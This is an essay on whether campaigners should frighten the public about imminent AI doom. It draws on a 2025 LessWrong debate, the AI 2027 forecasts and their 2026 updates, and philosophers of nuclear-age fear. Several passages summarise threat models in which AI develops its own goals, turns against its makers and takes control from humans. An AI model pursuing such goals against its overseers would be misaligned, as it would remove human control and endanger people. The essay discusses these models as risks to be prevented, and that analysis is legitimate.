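# Whether to Scare People into Action over Imminent AI Doom, and What Fear Does to Judgement

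## The question and the 2025 exchange that posed it

Some researchers and writers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may soon kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Either outcome is commonly called AI doom. People who worry about it have long disagreed over how to talk to the public. Some want to frighten people into acting while there is time. Others, including people who take the danger seriously, reply that nobody can stay usefully afraid for years, and that fear impairs people's reasoning just when they need it.

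In this debate, an alarm is a public warning of a grave and near danger. It need not frighten anyone. A geologist can calmly tell a town to leave by Thursday. A fear appeal is narrower because it uses a threat to frighten people into a recommended action, such as quitting smoking or, in this case, pressing a government to restrain AI companies. Most of the disagreement is about fear appeals, though the people disagreeing don't always distinguish them from plain warnings.

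A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. Careful forecasters give a spread of probabilities over dates, because a single year would hide how unsure they are. The choice of event also matters. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several candidates, including when an AI system gains a particular skill, when AI takes over AI research, the point after which no human decision can change the outcome, a takeover that everyone can see, and the death of every human being. Two people can agree about when AI will gain the skill but disagree widely about when everyone would die. Imminent doom is doom that someone expects within a few years, and much of the dispute is about how many years that is.

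### Why anyone expects doom soon

The argument that AI is deadly and the argument that it is close are separate and come from different sources. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the first in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop their own goals, that these goals will bring them into conflict with people, and that people would lose badly to a superintelligence, meaning an AI smarter than any human being. They call for an immediate halt to developing one. None of these claims implies a date, so a reader could accept them all and still expect superintelligence in 2090.

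For dates one has to go to forecasters. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the forecast in the background of the 2025 debate, is a story that follows an invented company, OpenBrain, period by period through the coming years. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI the year before, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it lively. The plot depends on a feedback loop in which AI gets good enough at coding to speed up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. In the scenario, this loop leads from fully automated coding to superintelligence within the single year 2027. It has two endings, one in which humans lose control and a more hopeful one in which they slow down.

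They said their goal was predictive accuracy and that they were not exhorting anyone. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. They added the note to prevent misunderstandings such as taking the year in the title for their central estimate, which was later.

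Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo heads, moved his median forecast for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines automated coding as the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

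The largest jump came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" likely to arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

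A report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the pace of progress inside the AI company Anthropic moved them most. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news story about the update, METR spent eleven weeks on the study and estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also offered what it called a guess that AI itself now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. But under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The public version of the report also omits the evidence behind METR's judgement that growth in computing power could not explain the change. Kokotajlo, sharing the new forecast, wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

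Others who follow the field closely shifted their views less. Mowshowitz thought the superhuman researcher was somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, and considered it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity would lose control of its future that year. He also reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and noted that there are many sceptics.

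Most of this evidence is about what AI will be able to do. To conclude that doom will follow, one also needs either the full argument of Yudkowsky and Soares or Lifland and colleagues' more modest claim that companies are not on track to align very capable AI (make it reliably pursue what its makers intend). So a person can believe that such AI is a year away and still be quite unsure whether doom is too.

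### The burning house and the quicksand

The clearest version of the dispute about fear appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and that became the main online hub of what its members call the rationalist community. In June 2025 Michael Smith, who writes there as Valentine, posted *Consider chilling out in 2028*. Smith had been around the rationalists since 2011 and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on clear thinking, though by his own account he mostly left the community in late 2018.

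Valentine's best guess was that people were exaggerating the danger but had not made it up. He was bothered by how the AI-risk community around LessWrong responded to it. He wrote that for about two decades the community had followed basically one strategy, which was to frighten people into action. Usually this meant getting them to give money or help frighten more people, and sometimes it meant getting them to take up alignment research or recruit others who could.

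He allowed that this makes sense in a house on fire, where people should be alarmed because it gets them moving and the danger will be over soon. Suppose instead that the house is sinking into quicksand over decades. The occupants will still die in the end, but they can't sustain a fight-or-flight response for that long. If they have no quick way out, alarm leaves them exhausted and scared while the house keeps sinking.

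The two houses differ in more than speed. A burning house normally has a door, and the people inside know to leave. Valentine's warning about the quicksand depends on there being no "plausible pathway" to a quick solution, and a short timeline does not create one. If AI doom were two years off and nobody knew what an ordinary person could do about it, the situation would be as urgent as the fire but, like the quicksand, have no known way out. Psychologists who study fear appeals call the missing element efficacy, the belief that an action would reduce the danger and that one is able to take it.

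One commenter accepted the analogy but disagreed about which house people were living in, writing that it was the sinking one a few decades ago and is now the one on fire. Elsewhere in the thread, Valentine answered a similar point by saying that a person trapped in a burning building can have a panic attack, and will then struggle to do anything about the fire, however good the proof that the building is burning.

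### Why January 2028

Valentine's post proposed that if January 2028 came and the situation felt basically as it did in mid-2025, the community should stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. He did not ask anyone to calm down immediately, and he had pre-ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book and wished that push well. He compared his proposal to a stop-loss order, which an investor leaves with a broker to sell a share if it falls to a set price, so that the decision doesn't depend on how the investor feels on the day. He picked the date because *AI 2027* had laid out a specific course of events, and by then everyone would be able to see how much of it had happened.

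The proposal came from a suspicion that talk of doom seems to grow ever more urgent while repeating itself. Valentine borrowed a friend's comparison with the Shepard tone, an audio illusion in which a looping sound seems to rise in pitch for ever. He guessed that in 2028 people would hear that timelines were a little longer than they had thought, but that the great event was still just around the corner.

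Commenters objected most to the date. One wrote that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few of them. He estimated that the proposal made no sense under about 80% of the forecasts on record. Kokotajlo, commenting on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, said he had honestly believed the short timeline when he wrote the scenario and now put the odds at 50% by the end of 2028. Another commenter thought the advice was backwards, and that people should rest now and sprint when the end gets near. Valentine conceded that he had misjudged what people were predicting, and that a date with collective force would be much harder to set. But he still worried that fear was distorting the forecasts, and wrote that if nobody could tell for at least a decade whether it was, that began to sound like astrology.

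*AI 2027* did announce longer timelines for a while, as Valentine expected, but by November 2026 Lifland and colleagues read METR's figures as showing that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. That counts against his guess that the forecasts would only ever slip. It doesn't rule out his Shepard tone comparison, because he also predicted that things would keep looking more dire, and they do. The sense of danger would rise whether the danger was rising or the community was frightening itself. METR's measurements are better evidence than anybody's mood, but they measure ability, which is only part of what people fear.

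### The reply and the concession

The question takes its form from a comment near the end of the thread. The commenter agreed that predictions would keep shifting if AI advanced without ever becoming really dangerous, and favoured agreeing on a date to reconsider, but thought 2028 was far too early. If scaring people is the right response to imminent doom, the commenter argued, it stays right until people are extremely confident that doom is not imminent, because frightening people is bad but extinction is far worse. The commenter suggested stopping at something like the 99th percentile of the community's forecasts, the date by which those forecasts give a 99% chance that doom would already have become apparent. This argument assumed that scaring people is the best thing to do when doom is imminent, and the commenter was not sure of that.

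Valentine replied that he was seriously sceptical of the assumption, for two reasons. First, the "imminent" doom under discussion was still years away, and people cannot stay both actively scared and useful for that long; he thought they go numb and adjust instead. Second, fear distorts thinking. If a community accepts "but it's dire!" as a reason for scaring people, it rewards whoever makes the direst claims, and once it is too easy to raise the alarm, everybody's beliefs start to shift towards what frightens them.

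He then conceded that freaking everyone out about AI doom might make a lot of sense if people were pretty confident it was coming within the next year. But he wanted the bar for making that call to be very high.

That concession leaves the two of them closer than they look. Neither thinks fear is always wrong or always right. The commenter would keep up the alarm while there is any serious chance that doom is near, and Valentine would hold it back until people are confident that doom is very near. Many cases fall between those positions, including the end of 2026. Christiano's six to twelve months, as Mowshowitz reports it, is a warning of what could happen and not a confident prediction, so it does not meet Valentine's condition. But it concerns the coming year and comes from someone the field takes seriously, whereas the doom Valentine had in mind when he wrote was years off.

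Much of the remaining disagreement is factual, and a forum thread could not settle it. The commenter's argument fails if frightened people don't act, or if their actions don't reduce the danger. Valentine's claim that people go numb concerns how long fear lasts, so it matters less the nearer doom is, and how near it is remains disputed. Even a short burst of fear might do lasting harm if it impairs people's judgement, or if the year passes without disaster and they stop believing whoever raised the alarm.

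## The case for frightening people

Defenders of fear argue that it makes people think. The argument is at least as old as Aristotle, who in the *Rhetoric*, his handbook on persuasion, defined fear as a pain or disturbance that comes from picturing a destructive or painful evil in the future. The evil has to seem close. He observed that everyone knows they will die, but this doesn't trouble them because death is not near. People also have to believe that the evil is likely to strike them personally, in a particular form and at a particular time.

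Too much horror also puts an end to fear. Aristotle wrote that men who are under the lash and nearly dead are no longer afraid, because they have grown callous about the future. He thought a frightened person needs at least a faint expectation of escape, since fear makes people think about what to do and nobody does that when things are hopeless. Leighton suggests in *Aristotle's Understanding of Fear's Expression* that hope and deliberation connect fear to action in Aristotle's account. If so, a speaker who leaves a frightened audience without hope defeats the purpose of frightening it. Valentine's sinking house, which has no quick way out, raises the same problem.

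Aristotle thought an orator sometimes ought to frighten an audience, and should do so by pointing out that the danger has struck people stronger than the listeners and is striking people like them. Anyone warning of AI doom lacks such examples. The philosophers who took up the subject after 1945 had a similar difficulty, since Hiroshima showed what a bomb does to a city but nobody had seen the end of mankind.

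### Dangers too large to feel

Günther Anders, a German Jewish philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, thought people were not nearly frightened enough. In February 1959 he taught a two-day seminar on the moral problems of the atomic age at the Free University of Berlin. His students asked for a document to discuss afterwards, and he gave them a set of theses, available in Spanish as *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (Anders, 2019).

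The central idea of the theses is a mismatch between what people can make and what they can imagine. Anders called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire for humankind. People with nuclear weapons have built something they can't picture, which is the reverse of the ordinary utopian's problem of picturing a world he can't build. Anders had argued in an earlier text, *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (Anders, 1957), that feeling lags behind too. He wrote that a person can repent the murder of one man and perhaps imagine the murder of ten, but that destroying a hundred thousand people causes no difficulty at all. He proposed the word "supraliminal" for a stimulus too big to produce a reaction, by analogy with "subliminal", the psychologists' word for one that is too small.

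Anders believed that feeling normally restrains what people do. If so, people who can't feel afraid of the bomb have lost a restraint, and their calm is no sign of good sense. He wrote that people were living in an age of inability to fear, not the age of anxiety they commonly spoke of, and he partly blamed the division of labour. People assume that the bomb is a matter for politicians and generals, so they leave the worrying to them. Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World* extends a related idea of his, that long chains of command let people forget what they are doing, to an engineer who deploys an AI model that turns against its creator.

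Anders concluded that people must work at being afraid. *Welcome to the Anderscene* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2024) quotes an English version in which he tells readers to "have the courage to be frightened, and to frighten others, too". He wanted people to take to the streets rather than panic or hide, and to ignore anyone who mocked their fear as cowardice. He also wanted it to be a loving fear, felt for everybody, including generations not yet born.

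Some AI campaigners explain public indifference in much the same way. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide from PauseAI, points out that people instinctively fear heights, sharp teeth and sudden noises, and that a superintelligent AI sets off none of these fears. It adds that people do not care ten times as much about a thousand deaths as about a hundred. The writer admits to feeling stressed while working on the guide, and grants that stress can paralyse as well as motivate. The guide ends by suggesting actions such as writing a letter or going to a protest. These suggestions supply the hope that Aristotle required, provided the reader believes that following them would make a difference.

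The obvious objection to Anders is that he asks for something people can't do, and he partly conceded this. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, he wrote in *Ten theses on Chernobyl* that staying constantly aware of an invisible danger seems to be beyond anyone's psychological capacity. He still thought people had to try, and had already argued in the Berlin theses that they must keep trying even if they repeatedly fail. That may be sound ethics, but a campaign has to be designed around what people can actually do.

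Anders also wanted the fear to last for ever. He argued that even if governments destroyed every bomb, people would still know how to build one, so the threat would remain and people should stay afraid. Someone who thinks the world will either avoid AI doom or suffer it within two years asks the public to be afraid for a much shorter time. Valentine's complaint about endless alarm therefore applies fully to Anders, but applies to the person with the two-year forecast only if they keep extending it.

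Others doubted that fear would make people wiser. Arms Control Wonk's *Human Values in the Atomic Age* (2013) excerpts a 1953 essay in which Wayne Leys, a writer on ethics and policy, flatly denied that fear of the bomb was the beginning of wisdom.

### Giving bad forecasts more weight

Hans Jonas, a friend of Anders from their student days, was more concerned with slow disasters. He thought plain fear would mostly keep people out of nuclear war, because anyone can feel the threat of a violent death. Rising consumption and population growth don't produce that feeling, since the worst harm will fall on people not yet born. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he therefore called for people to cultivate fear deliberately. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, describes two resulting duties, first to work out what the distant calamity would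 be like and then to let the thought of it affect us.

Jonas called this a heuristics of fear, using "heuristic" in its literal sense of a way to find something out. People know what they don't want much sooner than they know what they want, so anyone trying to learn what they value in human life should imagine losing it and notice what makes them recoil. He thought Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* was useful in this way. The imagined future need not be likely, because at this stage it only has to illustrate a value.

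Jonas also argued that modern technology has effects reaching further than anyone can foresee, and that these may include the end of humanity or of whatever makes human beings human. He held as a moral axiom that nobody may gamble with either. His rule for making decisions was therefore that when the stakes are that high and the forecasts disagree, people should give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss.

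Jonas's axiom is stricter than weighing harms against benefits. PauseAI reasons that a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth should count as much as the certain death of 80 million. By that arithmetic, the risk would be worth taking if the chance of doom were small enough or the benefit large enough. The forum commenter who answered Valentine was also weighing harms against benefits, which requires at least a rough idea of the odds. Jonas's axiom rules out the gamble whatever the benefit, as long as doom is a real possibility.

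His rule faces the standard objection to strict precaution. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* argues that such precaution forbids every course of action, including inaction. Halting AI could also end in disaster, such as a pandemic that kills everyone and that a more capable AI would have stopped. Jonas avoids much of the difficulty by applying the rule only to threats against humanity as a whole, which excludes nearly all everyday risks. But if halting AI and continuing to develop it could both conceivably end in extinction, people can't use the rule to choose between them and still have to compare probabilities.

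There is also a political worry, because Jonas doubted that comfortable people would give up their habits willingly. He considered whether a well-meaning tyranny might become necessary, and perhaps a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Dinneen defends him by reading these passages as fear appeals themselves, meant to make people change freely before anyone needs to impose the tyranny. But Dinneen also places the heuristics of fear between the good lie and the grim truth, because it presents a worst case that may never happen.

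Jonas's argument may justify acting on an unlikely forecast, but it gives nobody a reason to tell the public that the forecast is likely. A campaigner could easily move from the first to the second. Jonas seems to have recognised the difference, since he hoped that the grim truth itself might inspire the many and not only a few.

### A prophecy meant to fail

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who draws on both men, argues in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* that people can know something with certainty and still be unable to believe it. He thinks the usual talk of precaution is wrong to assume that people fail to act because they aren't sure enough of the danger. Scientists had told the world about global warming more than 25 years before he wrote, and few had listened. He also recalls how Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, explained why many European Jews refused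 to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform there. Levi quoted an old German adage that things which are not morally possible cannot exist.

People normally think of the future as a set of branching paths. A catastrophe lies along some of them, so it remains merely possible and is easy to put out of mind. Dupuy's remedy, enlightened doomsaying, is to treat the catastrophe as part of a future as fixed as the past, and to look back at the present from the day after it.

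His model is a parable by Anders about Noah, who has grown tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously. Noah puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning a beloved child or his wife may wear, and walks into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died, and he answers that they have. They ask when, and he says "Tomorrow". He is mourning them today because by the day after tomorrow nobody will be left to do it. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false", and a roofer soon joins them.

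The carpenter's offer exposes the paradox, which Dupuy acknowledges. If the deaths are fixed, the ark is pointless, but if the ark can prevent them, they were never fixed and what Noah said was untrue. Ordinary warnings avoid this problem because they describe what will happen unless somebody acts. Dupuy compares them to radio traffic reports, which are broadcast partly to keep drivers off congested roads. But he can't fall back on ordinary warnings, because in his fixed future anything that is not going to happen is impossible, so there would be nothing to prevent.

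His answer is that a catastrophe becomes necessary only by happening. Beforehand it is improbable and might not occur, but in retrospect it was bound to. He finds this double view in tragedy, where Oedipus meets his father at a crossroads and kills him by what looks like both accident and fate. This describes well how people talk about disasters afterwards, but it is hard to see how anyone could hold both thoughts in advance and be moved by them. A listener who fully believed that doom was fixed would be as hopeless as Aristotle's man under the lash. The carpenter picks up his tools presumably because he takes Noah to mean that the flood will come unless he helps.

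If a warning works, the disaster never comes, and people laugh at whoever predicted it. Jonas thought this unjust and wrote of such alarmists, "To have been wrong may be their merit." Anders similarly ended his Berlin theses by explaining that he had written them to keep them from coming true.

They have a point, but an uneventful year looks the same whether a warning worked or there was never any danger. Anyone whose prediction failed could claim that their warning had worked, so crediting a warning requires showing that the danger was real and tracing what people did about it.

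### Waiting for a fire alarm

All three philosophers start from people's failure to feel or believe in a danger. The best-known version of the argument about AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), starts instead from how people behave around others. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people across roughly the full range of mental work.

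Yudkowsky relied on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in 1968. They piped smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it. If each student in a group had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, the chance of nobody reporting it would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2%.

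Yudkowsky attributed this to pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others privately think because everyone is hiding it. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm while glancing at the others, who are also acting calm. He argued that a fire alarm works less by informing people than by making it socially safe to react. Smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

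Yudkowsky argued that anyone waiting for an undeniable sign of AGI would wait too long, because he expected the signs to stay open to argument until almost the end. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, but he oversaw the first one three years later.

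METR's estimate of faster progress inside Anthropic is a fair example of a sign that people can dispute. Its range was so wide that readers who did not want to act could point to the low end.

The essay is mainly an argument against waiting. It supports raising an alarm early more than it supports frightening people as a technique. The experiment is also limited, because the smoke was harmless and the students only had to take a short walk to report it. It shows that being with other people can stop someone from making an easy check. Halting AI would be enormously expensive, so people might hesitate for reasons other than embarrassment.

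Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She took seriously the idea that people hide their fear out of shame, but doubted that a group needs one unmistakable signal to get over that shame. Real alarms often fail to get people moving. PauseAI cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, when survivors in the World Trade Center waited six minutes on average before leaving, and about a thousand people first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks.

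Grace thinks a fire alarm is only one of the things that can free a group to act. Evidence can build up gradually, and people can make a worry respectable by discussing it openly. It also helps if they have a reason to act that doesn't require them to admit they are scared. Someone who suspects that the group is holding them back can ask what they would do if they were alone. Most of this can happen without frightening anyone. Her reply weakens the case for seeking one great shock, but not the case for speaking early.

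### What a calm voice tells people

The smoke experiment also bears on how people should speak. When Latané and Darley interviewed the students who had not reported the smoke, many said they had decided it wasn't from a fire. They thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and a couple thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They seem to have treated the actors' calm as evidence about the smoke, since embarrassment alone doesn't explain these beliefs. The actors had said nothing false, but had only shrugged and gone on writing.

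Advocates of alarm think something similar happens when experts talk about AI. Most listeners can't check the technical argument, but they can judge whether the speaker behaves like someone who believes it. If a researcher says in a level voice that the technology might kill everyone, and then moves on to the next item, that calm suggests the researcher doesn't quite mean it. A researcher who is frightened but stays composed out of politeness may therefore leave the audience with a less accurate belief than one who lets the fear show.

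Some researchers had reasons to hide their worry. PauseAI quotes Jeff Clune as recalling that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". If enough of them kept quiet, outsiders would have underestimated how worried the field was. Out of a related concern, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, urges people to have the courage to state the danger without apology.

Aristotle wrote that people in danger at sea may be confident because they have no experience of bad weather or because they have the means to deal with it. A passenger watching them can't easily tell which. An AI expert's calm is hard to read for the same reason, and it may also be feigned.

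This argument justifies showing fear only when the speaker feels it. A speaker's tone is useful evidence only while it varies with what the speaker believes. If campaigners sound frightened because they have heard that fear works, listeners will sensibly stop relying on tone. Speakers can also show what they believe through their actions. For example, a geologist who has already packed their own car can credibly tell a town to leave without sounding afraid.

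## The case against years of fear

Valentine's objection applies even to people whose fear is sincere. He was mostly worried about the people giving the warnings, who had lived with the fear longest. He had been one of them, and writes on his LessWrong profile that he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the world's end "like an addictive drug".

### Exhaustion

The people in Valentine's sinking house wear themselves out because nobody can stay in fight-or-flight for decades. In *Consider chilling out in 2028* he added that people also burn out when a problem feels dire and nothing they do seems to affect it. He thought this described AI safety well. The results of two decades of effort looked ambiguous to him, and some projects might even have sped AI up. He believed the main contribution of the Center for Applied Rationality, which he had helped found, was arguably its part in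 inspiring Elon Musk to create OpenAI.

Some people who work long hours on AI risk said this didn't describe them. One commenter had worked about as hard as they knew how since 2015, some weeks for 50 hours and others for 70, and reported no particular gloom. They expected to work about as hard if their timeline were fifteen years longer. Another commenter warned that people say exactly this before they burn out. A third replied that burnout comes from work that never seems to bring results, not from long hours.

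If the third commenter is right, Valentine and the contented worker may both be describing their own lives accurately. The worker was building things that other people used, a reward that someone stuck on an unsolved research problem may never get. But in that case, the lack of visible progress does more of the damage than the years of fear. These are only a few self-reports, and anyone who had burned out badly was less likely to be around to comment.

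### What people give up in an emergency

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Anna Salamon, another co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, had already asked when it makes sense to put parts of normal life on hold for an emergency. Various people had told her they had done this because they considered AI risk an emergency.

Salamon's first principle concerns borrowing from the future, her term for getting more done today by skipping sleep, meals and exercise, or by running up credit card debt and calling in favours. This may be sensible for someone with a deadline in five hours, but someone with a year to work will probably do better by sleeping.

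Her second principle concerns how well people know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what they need, so they might reasonably take a mind-numbing job with excessive hours. Someone who doesn't know how to solve their problem should mostly keep their general abilities, even if time is short, because those abilities are more likely to help than whatever they would trade them for.

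Salamon thought AI risk was a problem of this kind. She wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period was a couple of years away, or more than thirty. But she based her advice mainly on people not knowing how to make AI safe, and less on the date. In Valentine's sinking house, the danger is slow and there is no exit, so it's hard to tell which of these makes alarm useless. On Salamon's account, the lack of an exit can be enough to make it useless. A shorter timeline wouldn't by itself justify giving up sleep, though a good plan might.

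She thought people were giving up the wrong things. Many had told her that AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had left them unable to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests. She saw people burn themselves out on fairly random machine-learning internships. She also opposed setting aside hopes of romance or children because of AI, though she admitted this was probably her hardest opinion to justify. She suspected that people who set aside their deepest personal goals find it harder to care about anything.

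Her evidence all comes from people she happened to know or hear from, and she didn't compare them with equally ambitious people in other fields. She had also noticed her Lyft drivers and strangers on Twitter treating all sorts of things as emergencies, which suggests that the habit is common and that fear of AI isn't its only cause.

Salamon acknowledged that emergencies can also be good for people. A friend who had cancer told her that coming close to death had shown them what mattered in life. AI risk might similarly prompt someone to find courage, or to make friends now instead of in a future that may never arrive. She proposed judging the effect by how people live afterwards. The alarm has probably woken up those who exercise, read and take an interest in new things, while those who live on stimulants in a house nobody would want to live in are probably borrowing from the future. One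 reader wrote in a later review that the essay had made them notice how attractive they found emergencies, because you just put out a fire, without any awkwardness or hard choices.

### Deceit and contempt

Valentine also thought that terrified people easily lose track of morality. He said he had seen people in the AI-risk community use the end to justify bad means, and deceive others about what their projects were for. They spoke respectfully to outsiders but acted as if outsiders weren't worth taking seriously. Some called ordinary people "NPCs", or non-player characters, the computer-controlled figures in a video game. He added that he hadn't always behaved well himself.

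If everyone will die unless a project succeeds, a lie that helps the project looks trivial. But a calm person could reason the same way, because the excuse depends on how much is at stake and not on how frightened the person is, so calming such people down wouldn't necessarily make them honest.

The evidence is thin as well. One commenter asked for prominent examples of people using the terms "NPC" and "normie", and suspected that only people on the fringes used them. Valentine couldn't supply any. His impression came from conversations and Twitter, and he had come across the terms most often about ten years earlier.

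Another commenter thought Valentine was describing a few coercive charities, and that the typical organisation argues for reducing AI risk as soberly as armed forces argue for defence. The commenter added that soldiers live with more fear than AI researchers do, and that this is a reason to look after soldiers, not to treat defence as less urgent. Valentine had said he objected to raising money for AI safety mainly by frightening people, not to the amount of effort going into it.

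### Numb people and indifferent people

Valentine was writing about people already committed to the cause, but a public campaign also has to reach people who have never done anything about it. Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist, and JoAnn Valenti wrote about such people in *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986), an article for activists against nuclear weapons. They asked why most Americans did nothing to prevent nuclear war when polls showed they knew the threat was dire.

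The anti-nuclear movement's most celebrated speaker was Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician. She went from town to town describing what would happen if a small nuclear warhead exploded there and then. Insiders called the speech a "bombing run", and thousands of activists traced their involvement to hearing it. Caldicott had revived the group Physicians for Social Responsibility, but by 1984 Jane Wales, who ran it, thought the speech's time had passed. Wales said the group had realised this when someone interrupted the speech to say that the audience knew all that and ask what they could do.

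Sandman and Valenti explained the inaction as psychic numbing, a term they borrowed from Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had studied survivors of Hiroshima. Lifton defined it as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel" in a 2022 conversation with the writer James Carroll about the war in Ukraine.

Sandman and Valenti took from Lifton the idea that inactive people might not be indifferent. They thought such people were working hard at not caring, and that the effort used up the energy they needed to act. Fear may get the attention of indifferent people, but it gives numb people more to shut out. Sandman and Valenti compared the danger to a house fire, as Valentine did almost forty years later. Graphic talk about fires may persuade a relaxed householder to buy a smoke alarm. Such talk is no use to someone whose house is already burning, and if that person is denying the fire, it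 can only deepen the numbness.

Sandman and Valenti didn't think all numbness was bad. They compared numbing to a strong medicine for fear that most people were overdosing on. Caldicott herself said that most of the time she didn't think about nuclear war, and that she sewed for her children and made cakes.

They admitted that experiments seemed to point the other way. Two recent reviews had found that scarier messages changed people's attitudes and behaviour more. But they replied that a typical study tried to make student volunteers care more about something they cared little about, such as wearing seat belts. Partly for ethical reasons, hardly anyone had tested fear appeals on people who were already very afraid. This is a good reason not to apply the results to terrified people, but it also means that nobody had tested their own claim, which they called a "wager".

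Numb people are also hard to distinguish from indifferent people, because both do nothing and report little fear. Robert Winer, a psychiatrist whom Sandman and Valenti quoted, thought most people experienced the nuclear threat as remote and vague, which would make them indifferent rather than numb. Anyone applying the 1986 advice to AI first has to establish which of the two their audience is. Sandman and Valenti expected frightening speeches to startle indifferent people into paying attention, so their argument against fear is weakest for an audience that has barely thought about AI doom.

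They also thought that frightening speeches gave committed activists new energy, because activism kept the activists' fear at a reasonable level. Valentine saw committed people wearing themselves out. Both could be right if activism steadies people only while they believe it's achieving something.

Lifton didn't share their distrust of fear. He told Carroll that people with too little fear become complacent, and that they need enough pressure to keep some nuclear fear without being overwhelmed. Lifton (1987) had argued in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* that picturing nothingness can force people to rebel and work to prevent it. His view is close to Anders's, except that Lifton wanted an upper limit on fear.

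Lifton also had a historical reason to distrust official calls for calm. In 1956 a US government panel that included psychiatrists recommended public discussion in an atmosphere of "calm deliberation", with fewer images of disaster. The panel worried that people who dwelt on annihilation would want to avoid nuclear war whatever the consequences and stop supporting policies that risked one. Its members evidently wanted less fear because they thought it influenced people.

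### Something to aim at

Sandman and Valenti proposed instead to reduce people's fear so that they would have less need to numb it. They recommended appealing to anger, love and hope, and getting people to act.

They preferred anger to guilt or depression because it turns attention outwards. Love gives people someone to protect, and almost all activists reported that they kept going more for those they loved than for themselves. They defined hope partly as confidence that a plan can work and that one's own part in it matters. They cited a 1983 study in which Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with the general public. The activists thought nuclear war more likely and worried about it more, but they were also more likely to think that people could prevent it. This is some evidence for hope, though some activists may have become hopeful only after they joined. It isn't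 evidence against fear, because the activists were also more worried than the public.

Action can come before any of these feelings. People collecting signatures had noticed that passers-by were more likely to read a leaflet after signing a petition than before. Sandman and Valenti explained this with cognitive dissonance theory, according to which people look for beliefs to justify what they have already done. They advised activists to offer newcomers an easy, public first step that felt effective, and not to make anyone feel too ignorant to join.

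Sandman and Valenti's advice about anger fits badly with Valentine's worries about contempt. Edward Snyder, a Quaker lobbyist, had warned that a movement which picks an enemy soon dehumanises people. Sandman and Valenti acknowledged this danger but still wanted activists to identify who was threatening the world's survival. AI campaigners who took this advice would presumably direct their anger at the companies, and might become more contemptuous as a result.

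Their view of hope was much closer to his. They complained that the movement had described nuclear apocalypse very well but had barely begun to describe a plausible world without nuclear weapons. They believed hope had drawn millions of people into the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals in 1982. Three years later, many of these recruits had lost faith in a freeze, and some had gone back to doing nothing.

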